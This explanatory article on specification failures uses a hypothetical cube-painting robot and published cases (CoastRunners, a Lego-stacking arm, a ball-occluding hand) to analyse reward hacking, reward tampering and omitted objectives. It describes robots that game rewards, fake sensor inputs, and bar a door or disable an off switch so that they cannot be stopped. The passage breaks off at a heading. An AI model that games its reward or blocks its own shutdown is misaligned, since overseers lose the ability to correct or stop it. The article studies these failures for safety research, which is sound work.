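# Specification failures in utility-maximising robots

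## The cube-painting robot and the terms needed to analyse it

A specification failure is harm that a machine causes because the objective its designers wrote down differs from the one they had in mind. The machine works as built, and nobody has to misuse it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) treated this as one source of accidents in machine learning, since a system that maximises its written objective can do harm even if it has learned perfectly from unlimited data. They noted that a gap between the task a designer has in mind and the actual result occurs in almost every branch of engineering. They expected the gap to matter more for systems that control things directly, because people cannot always correct or oversee what such systems do.

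The mechanism is easiest to see in a small model with one robot, one worker, ten cubes and four plans. The numbers are invented for illustration.

### The workshop

A workshop contains a tray of ten unpainted cubes, a wheeled robot arm with a paint sprayer, and one worker. A storeroom full of other goods opens off the workshop. The worker can end the shift at any time by walking out to a switch in the corridor. Otherwise, the shift ends when the paint runs out.

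The designers want the robot to paint the ten cubes red without hurting anyone. The intended objective is everything they want, including things so obvious that nobody wrote them down, such as leaving the worker unpainted and keeping the door open. The written objective is the reward or utility function that the robot receives, which in practice is a few lines of code.

### Agents, actions, plans and policies

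An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that train agents by reward, describes the interaction as a loop. The agent chooses an action based on its internal state, receives an observation from the environment, and updates that state before acting again. In the workshop, the robot receives a camera frame, revises its estimate of where the cubes and the worker are, and sends a command to its joints, wheels or sprayer.

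The action set is every action the agent can choose. It usually includes more than the designers had in mind. For example, a robot that can drive to the tray and lift a cube can probably also drive to the door and push a bench against it.

A plan is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them, that the agent can evaluate before acting. "Spray cube one, then cube two" is a plan, and so is "pause whenever the worker comes near". To evaluate a plan, the robot needs a model of the workshop good enough to predict what would happen if it carried the plan out.

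A policy is the rule, usually a learned one, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. It can run without any evaluation. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay by the blogger Yvain, describes a machine programmed to scan for blue and fire a laser at whatever blue it finds. If there is a blue hologram in the room, the machine fires at it, without effect, every time it comes in. An agent whose goal was to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector. Yvain then gives the robot human-level intelligence and a full understanding of how projectors work, and it still fires at the hologram, because nothing in the code connects that understanding to the laser. So a robot can seem to have a goal in one room when its behaviour in another shows that it doesn't.

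### Utility and reward

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A plan rarely guarantees its outcome, so a planner calculates the plan's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability under the plan and adding up the results.

$$EU(\text{plan}) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \text{plan})\, u(o)$$

Suppose each red cube is worth 1. A plan that leaves ten red cubes half the time and eight the other half has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. A utility maximiser is an agent that picks the available plan with the highest expected utility under its objective.

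The robot uses its utility function before it acts, to evaluate the outcomes it predicts. During training, it also receives a number called a reward after it acts, and a learning algorithm uses this number to make some actions more likely and others less.

On paper the two look almost the same, which is why people mix them up. Murphy defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected sum of rewards,

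$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action, and observes that choosing a policy this way is an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility. In the standard formalism, as de Font Reaulx puts it in a set of 2026 slides, reward "teaches and is the target". Some older work kept the jobs apart. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), an agent's reward reflects the state of the system at one moment, while its utility reflects the agent's ultimate goal and may depend on the whole history.

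The best-known argument against merging them is Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which concerns what the reward number does during training. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so. The robot may later learn that the button produces the reward and still have no tendency to seek the button, because button-seeking never preceded a reward. Turner limits the claim to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The first commenter under the essay accepted that learned policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything, but doubted that they depart from pure optimisation in the ways Turner described, since training does search for policies that collect a lot of reward.

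In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes argues the opposite about agents that choose their actions by reinforcement learning or search. He thinks large language models mostly do not choose this way. These algorithms follow the reward function as coded, without reference to what the programmer meant. He grants that they optimise imperfectly but denies that this helps much. An agent can miss the maximum of its reward function, or end up with a different goal, and still give no weight to whether people live or die.

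Both arguments matter for the cube-painting robot because a written objective can affect it in two ways. If the robot is a planner whose designers installed the objective as its utility function, the objective directly determines its choices. If the robot is a trained policy, the objective shaped its behaviour only during training. Suppose the training room contained only cubes. A reward for red objects and a reward for red cubes would have produced the same score, so the score alone can't show whether the resulting habits would extend to the worker's jacket. The workshop robot is assumed to be a planner, a utility maximiser in the strict sense, because its behaviour can then be read directly from a table.

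### Four plans and two scores

The designers write a reward, R1, that gives 1 point for every object that is red when the shift ends, although they meant to count only cubes. R1 is an overbroad reward, meaning a written objective that rewards outcomes its designers did not mean to reward. The term is close to the wording of the AI laboratory DeepMind (2020), which called a specification "too broad" if it leaves out one of the criteria for the wanted result.

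R1 also gives its reward only once, at the end. Many reward functions discount later rewards. In Murphy's example, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. R1 has no discount, so a longer shift does not reduce the robot's reward.

Judging the plans requires a second score that represents what the designers want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the same setup, with a true reward that expresses the designer's preferences and a proxy reward that only approximates it. The agent in the paper knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward then measures how good that policy is. Here R1 is the proxy, and the true score is the intended utility, defined as the expected number of cubes painted minus 1,000 times the chance of injuring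 the worker.

| Plan | Expected cubes painted | R1 score | Chance of injuring the worker | Intended utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Pause whenever the worker is near | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B. Never pause | 9.8 | 9.8 | 2% | −10.2 |
| C. Paint everything in reach, the worker included | 9.8 | 40 | 30% | −290.2 |
| D. Bar the door so that nobody can end the shift, then paint the storeroom too | 10 | 200 | 50% | −490 |

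The last column gives each plan's intended utility, which is the number of cubes painted minus 1,000 times the probability of injury. Plan B paints 9.8 cubes and has a 2% chance of injury, so its intended utility is 9.8 − 1,000 × 0.02 = −10.2. Plan C's is 9.8 − 300 = −290.2, and plan D's is 10 − 500 = −490.

R1 ranks the plans D, C, B, A from best to worst, the exact reverse of their ranking under the intended utility. By choosing D over A, the robot gains 191 points under R1, while the designers lose 499 under the intended utility.

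The order of the four plans stays the same for any weight on injury, *w*, above 40, so it does not depend on the exact figure of 1,000. Plan A beats plan B whenever 9 is greater than 9.8 − 0.02*w*, which is true when *w* is above 40. Plans B and C paint equally many cubes, so any positive weight puts B first. Plan C beats plan D once *w* exceeds 1. The order would change only if designers valued an injury at four trays of cubes or less.

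The intended utility simplifies the intended objective by leaving out the ruined stock in the storeroom and the worker's objection to being locked in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which also compares a human objective with a specified criterion, warns that human purposes may involve competing values and constraints, so an assessment has to make its standards explicit. The omissions don't affect the ranking in this table, because both occur only under plan D, which is already last and would score even lower if they were counted, but they might matter in a real workshop.

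### Why a working robot picks plan D

For each plan that its action set allows, the robot predicts how many objects will be red at the end of the shift. The predictions are 9, 9.8, 40 and 200, so it carries out the plan that scores 200. It may accurately predict the 50% chance of injury, but R1 has no term for injury. Better sensors would therefore give a more exact estimate of the danger without changing the robot's choice.

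None of this requires malice or a dislike of being stopped. Under R1, the worker is an object worth one point when red, like a cube or a bucket. Barring the door earns no points by itself, but it is part of plan D because a shift that nobody can cut short leaves time for the storeroom. An article in Scientific American similarly observes that a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. Byrnes compares this sort of foresight to bringing an umbrella when it might rain.

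Under R1, the robot would accept a 2% chance of hurting someone for a gain of only 0.8 of a point, the margin by which plan B beats plan A. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the general pattern with a robot that must move a box across a room and has a vase in its path. An objective that covers only the box gives no weight to anything else in the room, so an agent optimising it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage on the task.

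The harm does not require a fault either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses "accidental" harm to mean unintended harm, which does not imply that every component malfunctions. In the workshop, the camera, the sprayer and the planner all work as their makers intended. A fault might even prevent the harm, since a robot with a jammed wheel could not reach the door. Marklund and colleagues make the stronger argument that catastrophic risk comes from extraordinary competence. Their example is a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which can be expected to fall over and lie there, doing neither good nor harm. Their result depends on conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe, and a real sprayer flailing next to a person would not quite meet them. Broken robots do hurt people, but plan D needs a robot skilled enough to find the door, block it and work its way through a storeroom.

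R1 also counts red objects only at the end of the shift, so an injury at noon does not affect the count at six. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) works through a similar problem with a robot nanny. It gives the state "the baby is in the water" a utility of −0.2 and the state "the baby is rescued" a utility of 0.5. A robot that maximises its total utility over time therefore has reason to push the baby in so that it can perform a rescue. Averaging over the states does not fix this, because one rescue has the same average, 0.15, as a rescue followed by a push and a second rescue. One of the paper's proposed alternatives includes blame for the robot's own part in events, and scores the two histories 0 and −0.1 respectively. The intended utility for the workshop avoids the problem more crudely, by subtracting utility for an injury at any point in the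 shift.

Designers can intervene at four points. They can narrow the reward so that the robot earns points only for what they intended. They can remove actions such as blocking the door from the robot's action set. They can have a person or a separate program approve or reject each plan before the robot carries it out. And they can stop the robot's learning at deployment, when training ends and work in the real setting begins, so that points earned there cannot change its policy.

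## How a written objective departs from the intended one

R1 is wrong in two ways. It is overbroad, so plan C outscores plan B even though both paint the same number of cubes. It also omits injury, so plan B outscores plan A even though every point in both scores comes from a cube. An omitted term is anything the designers care about that the written objective leaves out. A side effect is a change to the world that the designers would mind but the objective doesn't account for.

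Designers can fix an overbroad reward by narrowing it, and an omitted term by adding it. Adding terms is harder, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every disruption in advance, from shorted sockets to damaged walls.

### Proxies, tampering and means

Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they reward something easier to measure, called a proxy. Suppose each cube takes 50 millilitres of paint and the designers reward the robot for every millilitre that leaves the tank. Ordinarily, the meter reading matches the number of painted cubes in the tray. But a robot that maximises the reading empties the tank down the drain. Scoring well on the written objective without achieving the intended result is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues give a similar example of an office-cleaning robot and a supply of bleach. They connect it to Goodhart's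 law, an observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The law covers several mechanisms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists some from a 2019 paper by Manheim and Garrabrant, and all of them could occur with the paint meter. If the meter over-reads at random, the highest-scoring shifts will include many that scored high only because it over-read. Paint leaving the tank goes onto the cubes up to 500 millilitres, but beyond that there are no cubes left to paint. The robot can also break the link between paint leaving the tank and paint reaching the cubes by opening the drain valve. Other people can adapt to the measure too. For example, a supplier who learns that the workshop judges its robots by volume has a reason to thin the paint. A proxy can remain reliable despite these mechanisms, but a correlation seen on ordinary days does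 not show that it will.

A robot can also interfere with its reward signal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses "reward process" for everything that produces the agent's reward: the program that computes it, the sensors that feed the program, and any channel through which people update it. Reward tampering is inappropriate influence on that process. The cube robot could tamper with the program by writing 1,000,000 into the register that holds its score, or with the input by hanging a photograph of red cubes in front of the camera. In the paper's toy world, an agent that should bring diamonds to a goal area can instead stick fake diamonds over its view. It gets the most reward by covering the whole view with them and then walking to the goal area.

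Tampering with the register helps only a robot that maximises the number the apparatus outputs. The workshop planner scores its predictions with its current utility function, and writing to the register makes nothing red. Everitt and colleagues analyse several design principles, one of which similarly has the agent judge future situations with its current reward function. They point out that preventing tampering still leaves the problem of specifying a good reward. For example, a tamper-proof robot with R1 would still carry out plan D.

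The remaining fault is to reward a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. Suppose the robot earns a tenth of a point each time it raises a loaded sprayer over an unpainted cube, because raising the sprayer comes before painting. It can keep earning points all shift by raising and lowering the sprayer. It has little reason to paint, since raising the sprayer over a painted cube doesn't earn the tenth of a point.

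### The red lamp and other hard cases

Suppose the robot uses no paint but switches on a red lamp above ten white cubes, and the ceiling camera detects ten red objects. The camera works, and the light reaching it really is red, so it is hard to say what the robot has interfered with.

Everitt and colleagues meet the same difficulty with a picture placed in front of a camera, since the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. They respond by considering only the features that matter to the task. The designers assume a relation between those features and the sensor reading, with some range of variation, and an agent tampers with the input when it pushes the relation outside that range. In the workshop, the feature that matters is paint, and the designers assumed that a cube that looks red has red paint on it. The lamp breaks that relation, so using it counts as tampering. A slight tint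 from the evening sun would fall inside the range if the designers had allowed for windows.

By contrast, a robot that paints only the faces the camera can see has gamed a proxy without tampering with the measurement. The designers knew which faces those were, and the camera still reports them accurately. The distinction is not always sharp, since the same paper separates tampering from gaming in its introduction but later classes input tampering as a kind of gaming. The label matters to the designers mainly because it points to a repair. They would control the lighting to stop the robot from using a lamp to make the cubes look red, and add a second camera to catch half-painted cubes. If they only ever wanted one photograph of red-looking cubes, using the lamp would be an easy success.

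Barring the door in Plan D is another borderline case. In the current model, it is a means to a longer shift, and the worker's confinement is a side effect. If the worker were leaving to correct the reward, barring the door with the bench would be tampering, because Everitt and colleagues count preventing updates to the reward function as a form of it.

### What it costs to leave something out

Some omissions from an objective do no harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model to determine when an omission must do harm.

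The model represents the state of the world as a list of L attributes, and a human wants more of every one. The attributes draw on shared, limited resources, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the constraint function C rises with every attribute. When $C(s) = 0$, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The human can describe only J < L of the attributes to the robot. The robot receives a proxy utility that depends only on those J attributes, and it moves the world through possible states towards the highest proxy utility available.

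In an example with two attributes, $p$ is the quality of the paintwork and $q$ is the worker's safety. Both draw on the same ten units of the robot's time, so $p + q \le 10$. Paintwork is worth 2 per unit. Safety is worth 1 per unit above zero and 10 per unit below zero, where injuries begin. These numbers are also invented and are separate from those of the four plans.

$$U(p,q) = 2p + g(q), \qquad g(q) = \begin{cases} q & \text{if } q \ge 0 \\ 10q & \text{if } q < 0 \end{cases}$$

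The designers mention only paintwork, and the workshop starts with five units of each.

| Paintwork *p* (the proxy) | Safety *q* | Human utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 12 | −2 | 4 |
| 15 | −5 | −20 |
| 20 | −10 | −60 |

At first the robot raises the designers' utility from 15 to 20 by moving time from safety, which is already ample, to paintwork, which they value more. After that, each extra unit of paintwork adds 2 to utility, but the resulting loss of safety subtracts 10. If safety cannot drop below 0, the robot stops when utility is 20, and the designers are better off than when they started, despite the omission. If safety can drop to −10, utility falls to −60.

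Writing an objective that mentions safety but omits paintwork does not help, because the robot would degrade the paintwork, perhaps by stripping finished cubes to save time. If paintwork can fall no lower than −10, utility would end at 0, below the 15 it started from.

The first theorem is that if the world settles at some final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. The world would therefore not have settled.

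An omitted attribute may still be acceptable at its floor, as the floor of 0 shows. The second theorem covers when a low enough floor is unacceptable, and its condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if, for every level $u$, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every omitted attribute, there is a threshold B such that optimisation lowers the human's utility to $u$ or below whenever the attribute's floor is below B. In the example, with safety omitted, the threshold for any $u$ below 20 is $(u - 20)/8$, and a floor of −10 gives a utility of −60.

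The proof takes all the states that the human would rate at $u$ or better and picks the one with the highest proxy score. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. From there, the robot can raise the proxy further by lowering an omitted attribute, provided that attribute's minimum is low enough. A robot that keeps raising the proxy therefore exceeds the highest proxy score of any state rated $u$ or better, and from then on it is in a state rated worse than $u$.

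Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that are sufficient for compactness and easier to check. An attribute's sensitivity is roughly how much utility changes per unit of resource spent on it. This sensitivity must never increase as the attribute grows, and must tend to zero. Utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and an extra unit of any attribute must always require at least some fixed minimum of resources. The two-attribute case is compact even though its sensitivities level off at 2 and 1 instead of tending to zero.

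### The remedies and the referees

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies and a combination of them. The robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. In the example, this prevents harm, but at the start it also prevents the robot from helping, because all ten units are in use and it cannot improve the paintwork without changing safety. It could help only if some of its time were idle.

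The human could instead check in at regular intervals and either supply a new proxy or switch the robot off. This does not help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first check. The best guarantee is then to switch it off at once. Checking in works better if the robot is efficient, meaning that it changes the attributes no more than its proxy gain requires. The human can then name the attributes that are currently most sensitive, and utility is sure to rise for a while. In the workshop, the designers would name paintwork and stop when safety fell to 0, at a utility of 20, the highest the constraint allows. If the robot travels two units further before the next check, utility falls to 4. The robot must also leave people able to adjust its objective, which a barred door would prevent.

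The combined remedy keeps the omitted attributes constant while the human repeatedly names the most and least sensitive attributes. The robot moves resources from the least to the most sensitive, and the process converges on the best possible state. It needs the assumptions of both remedies, and each would be hard to implement by the paper's own account.

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* in 2020, published the referees' reports on the paper. One referee thought that the results depended mostly on the assumption that utility and cost rise with every attribute, and restated the second theorem as a near-tautology: utility can fall without limit unless the robot can travel without limit and not lose utility. The same referee called the assumption of separate terms incredibly strong. Another objected that holding attributes constant is often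 undesirable, since a robot whose proxy omits the height of a growing tree would have to keep cutting the tree. That referee also pointed out that finding the most sensitive attributes requires the true utility function, which anyone who had it could give to the robot directly.

Another referee rejected the set-up because it presupposes an agent that can do almost anything, whereas engineers build systems for particular tasks and test each objective before relying on it. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer noted the concern about present-day relevance but judged that the value of formalising "accepted lore" outweighed it. Rohin Shah also praised the formalisation in his Alignment Newsletter. In the same issue, he said that he does not much like the wider picture in which AI risk comes from utility maximisers with the wrong reward, and guessed that this was a minority view.

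The objection about rising costs is strongest in the workshop. In the model, every attribute competes for the same resources, so the robot always gains by reducing any attribute the designers left out. Many things in a real workshop don't compete with painting. The designers never mention the clock on the wall, but the robot leaves it alone because stopping it would free no resources. The worker's safety does compete, since pausing takes time. The theorem is therefore a warning about omitted things that compete with the task. It also doesn't cover overbroad rewards, because the proxy in the model rewards only things the human wants.

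### Means rewarded as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines rewards like the tenth of a point for a raised sprayer. Its example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In a workshop version, the robot is waiting for a tray, standing ready with a loaded sprayer, or finishing the tray. The reward is 0 for waiting, −1 for standing ready (say, because the sprayer drips), and a large M for finishing. From ready, "move" finishes the tray, and the robot then returns to waiting. From waiting, "move" succeeds only with a small probability ε, so trays are rare. The designers want the highest average reward per step.

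With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a robot that always moves on takes 102 steps per tray on average and earns 99 points per tray, or 0.97 a step. Suppose the written reward gives 5 points for standing ready but is otherwise correct. Standing ready forever then earns 5 points a step, while finishing trays earns 105 points every 102 steps, or about 1.03 a step. The robot therefore holds the sprayer over the tray indefinitely, which earns −1 a step under the reward the designers intended, the worst possible average. Any reward above 0.99 for standing ready would have the same effect when a finished tray is worth 100.

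The paper calls this mistake the conflation of reward and value. The value of a state is the reward the agent can expect from there on, measured against the average. Standing ready has a reward of −1 but a value about 97 points above that of waiting, because a finished tray is one step away. A written reward $\hat r$ conflates the two if, after rescaling by some $c > 0$ and shifting by some $k$, it is a blend of the true reward $r$ and the value $V_*$:

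$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta\, V_*, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

With the numbers above, a β of just over 2% is enough to make the robot stand still. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the best-scoring policy the worst one. A small degree is enough because the robot can collect the reward for standing ready at every step, but the reward for a tray only about once in a hundred steps.

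The paper identifies two properties that make an environment sensitive in this way. Some states offer high reward but the agent cannot visit them often, and other states offer high value and can be visited often but have a reward well below average. The theorem covers only the three-state example. The paper's definition of conflation is also, by its own account, probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend.

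Designers can introduce the fault themselves, since they often reward progress to speed up learning. This practice, called reward shaping, need not do harm. A 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell gives a way to do it that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The fault can also arise when a program learns the reward from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. The usual learning method assumes that people compare only the rewards within the two stretches of behaviour they are shown. If they also consider what each stretch leads to, the method can mistake value for reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that this conflation is complete, with the learned reward equal to the value function plus a constant, when the comparisons are between single steps from the same state, data are unlimited, and there are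 enough comparisons to link all the states.

In one hypothetical case, the designers' final goal is for the robot to shut down, but they also reward it for steps towards shutting down. The robot then has a reason to stay on so that it can keep taking those steps and being rewarded for them.

### When a reward is hackable

A general definition of a bad proxy covers all these cases without reference to their causes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Write $G_1(\pi)$ and $G_2(\pi)$ for the expected totals of policy π under two rewards. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

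$$G_1(\pi) > G_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad G_2(\pi) < G_2(\pi').$$

R1 and the intended utility rank all six pairs of the four plans in opposite order, so they are as hackable as four plans allow. If the designers patch R1 by subtracting 1,000 times the chance of injury, but still reward every red object, plans A to D score 9, −10.2, −260 and −300. Their intended utilities are 9, −10.2, −290.2 and −490. Both rank the plans in the same order, so the patched reward is unhackable on these four plans.

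Once the robot may choose at random, the patched reward can reverse the intended order of two policies. For example, the robot could toss two coins, then follow plan A if both land heads and plan D otherwise. This policy scores −222.75 under the patched reward, which is better than plan C, but −365.25 under the intended utility, which is worse than plan C. A policy's expected total is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Two such sums can rank a few separate policies consistently, but once the policies fill a whole region, the sums will rank some pair in opposite orders unless they rank every policy alike or one of them is constant.

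*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems about unhackable rewards. If the policy set contains an open region, any two non-constant rewards that are unhackable relative to each other must be equivalent. If the set is finite and the visit counts of its policies do not all lie on one line, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. A robot with a fixed, finite list of policies can therefore have a safe proxy that differs from the true reward, but a robot free to mix its policies cannot. The paper finds a similar impossibility for planners whose predictions of the world are wrong, but in that setting a finite policy set provides no matching guarantee.

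Skalse and colleagues show that leaving terms out of a proxy or ignoring fine distinctions usually fails to make it safe. They see a tension between using rewards to specify narrow tasks and aligning AI systems with human values. For example, a reward for cubes alone is narrow, and the choice between plans A and B is enough to make it hackable.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) observes that the definition is also very strict. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no maximiser would choose either policy. In the coin-tossing example, the patched reward is hackable even though a robot that maximises it would choose plan A, which scores 9, and never toss the coins. For one of its results, the paper applies the definition to a set of only two policies, one derived from the proxy and one kept as a reference.

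### Tracing a failure to its source

The patched reward is still incomplete. It ignores ruined stock and pays for red buckets, and yet the robot that maximises it paints nine cubes and hurts nobody. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that incompleteness alone does not establish an unsafe specification. Different numbers do not establish it either, since doubling every score and adding 7 changes no choice. The paper's test concerns what the robot would choose. Let Π be the policies open to the robot and $\Pi_{\text{ok}}$ those that meet the designers' requirements. The written objective has a defect if

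$$\underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\arg\max}\; G_{\text{written}}(\pi) \not\subseteq \Pi_{\text{ok}},$$

that is, if at least one of the top-scoring policies is unacceptable. R1 fails the test because of plan D. The patched reward passes, in this workshop and during this shift. If the worker goes home and leaves the robot running, the chance of injury is zero, the storeroom is again worth 190 points, and the same reward fails. Whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions available.

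The test is more lenient than unhackability because it does not require every rise in the score to be an improvement, which also makes it the better guide for a pure maximiser. Failing the test shows only that harm is possible, and a locked storeroom or a person who vetoes plans could still prevent that harm.

An accident does not show that the objective was at fault, either. According to the same paper, investigators should trace an observed failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of them. Suppose the worker ends up with red paint on one sleeve. Investigators would first work out which available plan scores highest under the written objective. If that plan includes painting the worker, as C and D do, the specification is defective. If the highest-scoring plan is harmless and the robot followed another, the learning is suspect. For example, a policy trained only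 around cubes may have learned to spray anything at tray height, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. If the robot was following plan A and the nozzle jammed open, the fault lay in execution. Causes can also combine, as when an overbroad reward taught the robot to spray too widely and a jammed nozzle made the stain bigger.

Amodei and colleagues also sort accidents by stage, and they include a cause that can be easy to miss under this division. The designers may know the right objective but be able to check it only rarely, so that the robot extrapolates badly from a few samples. In the workshop, an example would be an inspector who judges every cube and sleeve correctly but visits only one shift in fifty.

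## Specification failures seen in trained systems

Nobody has built the cube-painting robot, but engineers have trained many systems on rewards with similar faults. Most of these systems are learned policies, whereas the workshop robot is a planner. Their failures can still come from the written objective, the learning or the execution, but published accounts often leave out the details needed to tell which.

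### A boat, an arm and a hand

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that the company trained on this score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

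The objective was at fault. According to OpenAI, circling earned more points than a boat can earn by completing the course in the normal way, so better training would not have made the agent finish the race. The company had used the game's existing score as the objective, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

The second case comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), in which a simulated robot arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. When only a finished stack earned a reward, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce a stack. The researchers therefore added intermediate rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for holding it at least 3 centimetres above the table, compared with 1 for a finished stack. They also added terms that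 rose smoothly as the arm approached the brick and, once it had gripped the brick, as it approached the stacking site.

While these rewards were being designed, the arm learned to flip the brick over because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) adds that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is upside down. It describes this as the reward for the whole stacking task, whereas the original paper places the mistake in the grasping reward. On both accounts, the reward was too broad because the arm could earn it without lifting the brick.

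It is harder to say whether the reward alone was to blame. Popov and colleagues report another failure in which the arm would not stack the bricks, because it would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. They treat a total reward above 100 in a 150-step trial as reliable stacking, so a finished stack evidently earns its reward at every step. Under the published values, the arm receives at most 0.5 a step for holding the brick and 1 a step for a finished stack. With most of the trial left, it would therefore score more by letting go and stacking, so an arm that holds on has failed to learn the best-scoring behaviour. The same would apply to the flipped brick if a finished stack also earned its full reward at the time. But the paper does not give the reward values in force when the failures occurred, so it is unclear how much of the fault lay in the learning.

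After the corrections, the arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. Popov and colleagues also taught the arm the task using only the reward for a finished stack, by starting practice trials at points along a successful attempt.

In its account of the boat, OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the agent from going in circles. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes such a method, which the company developed with DeepMind. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A program looks for the reward function that best explains the person's choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent on that function. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour.

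In a grasping task, a simulated hand that was supposed to pick up a ball instead placed itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The written objective was a reward function learned from people's choices, and the mistake came from those people, who could not judge depth from the image. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators see depth and says that this solved the problem, which supports that diagnosis. OpenAI does not say how many training runs produced the trick.

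### Sixty cases and no failure rate

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming from earlier lists and from other researchers. The causes they discuss include badly designed intermediate rewards (the boat), rewards that describe the desired outcome too loosely (the flipped brick), errors in human feedback (the hand), and simulator bugs. One simulated robot that should have learned to walk exploited a bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

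Krakovna and colleagues argue that such bugs are relevant to real machines, even though real floors don't have them, because the underlying fault is a false assumption about the surroundings, which designers can also make about the real world. Their example is a system for directing traffic whose designers never considered that the routing software might have security holes. They also point out that the ability to find loopholes also produces good solutions nobody expected, such as the move with which DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised Go experts in its match against Lee Sedol. They know of no objective way to tell loopholes from good solutions, and they warn that a better learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

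In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna calls the evidence for specification gaming strong, citing more than 70 examples along with similar behaviour in human systems. The examples show that the problem occurs in many kinds of task, but not how often, because people report striking cases and nobody keeps a matching list of the training runs in which a simple reward worked. Without that list, we can't tell whether failures are common enough to be alarming.

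Nearly all the well-known examples also come from games and simulations. One exception dates from 2004, when researchers trained a Lego Mindstorms robot to stay on a marked path. The robot could go forward, left or right, and the researchers expected it to drive forward and follow the bends. Instead it learned to zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two combinations of these actions. It then went back and forth along the straight first stretch, where staying on the path was easy. The written objective was at fault again, since it rewarded the robot for staying on the path but didn't reward progress along it. The robot's sensors were too limited for a reward based on its position, so the researchers added a reward for choosing to move forward.

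The shortage of physical cases is weak evidence that physical robots are safe from the problem. Learning by trial and error takes a lot of practice, which is one reason researchers use simulators. The Lego arm needed up to 10 million steps to learn the full task from scratch, the equivalent of almost 10 hours on 16 real robots. Popov and colleagues also ran initial experiments on a physical arm and found that performance and learning speed generally matched the simulation. They do not report whether the physical arm ever exploited a faulty reward.

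### AI Safety Gridworlds

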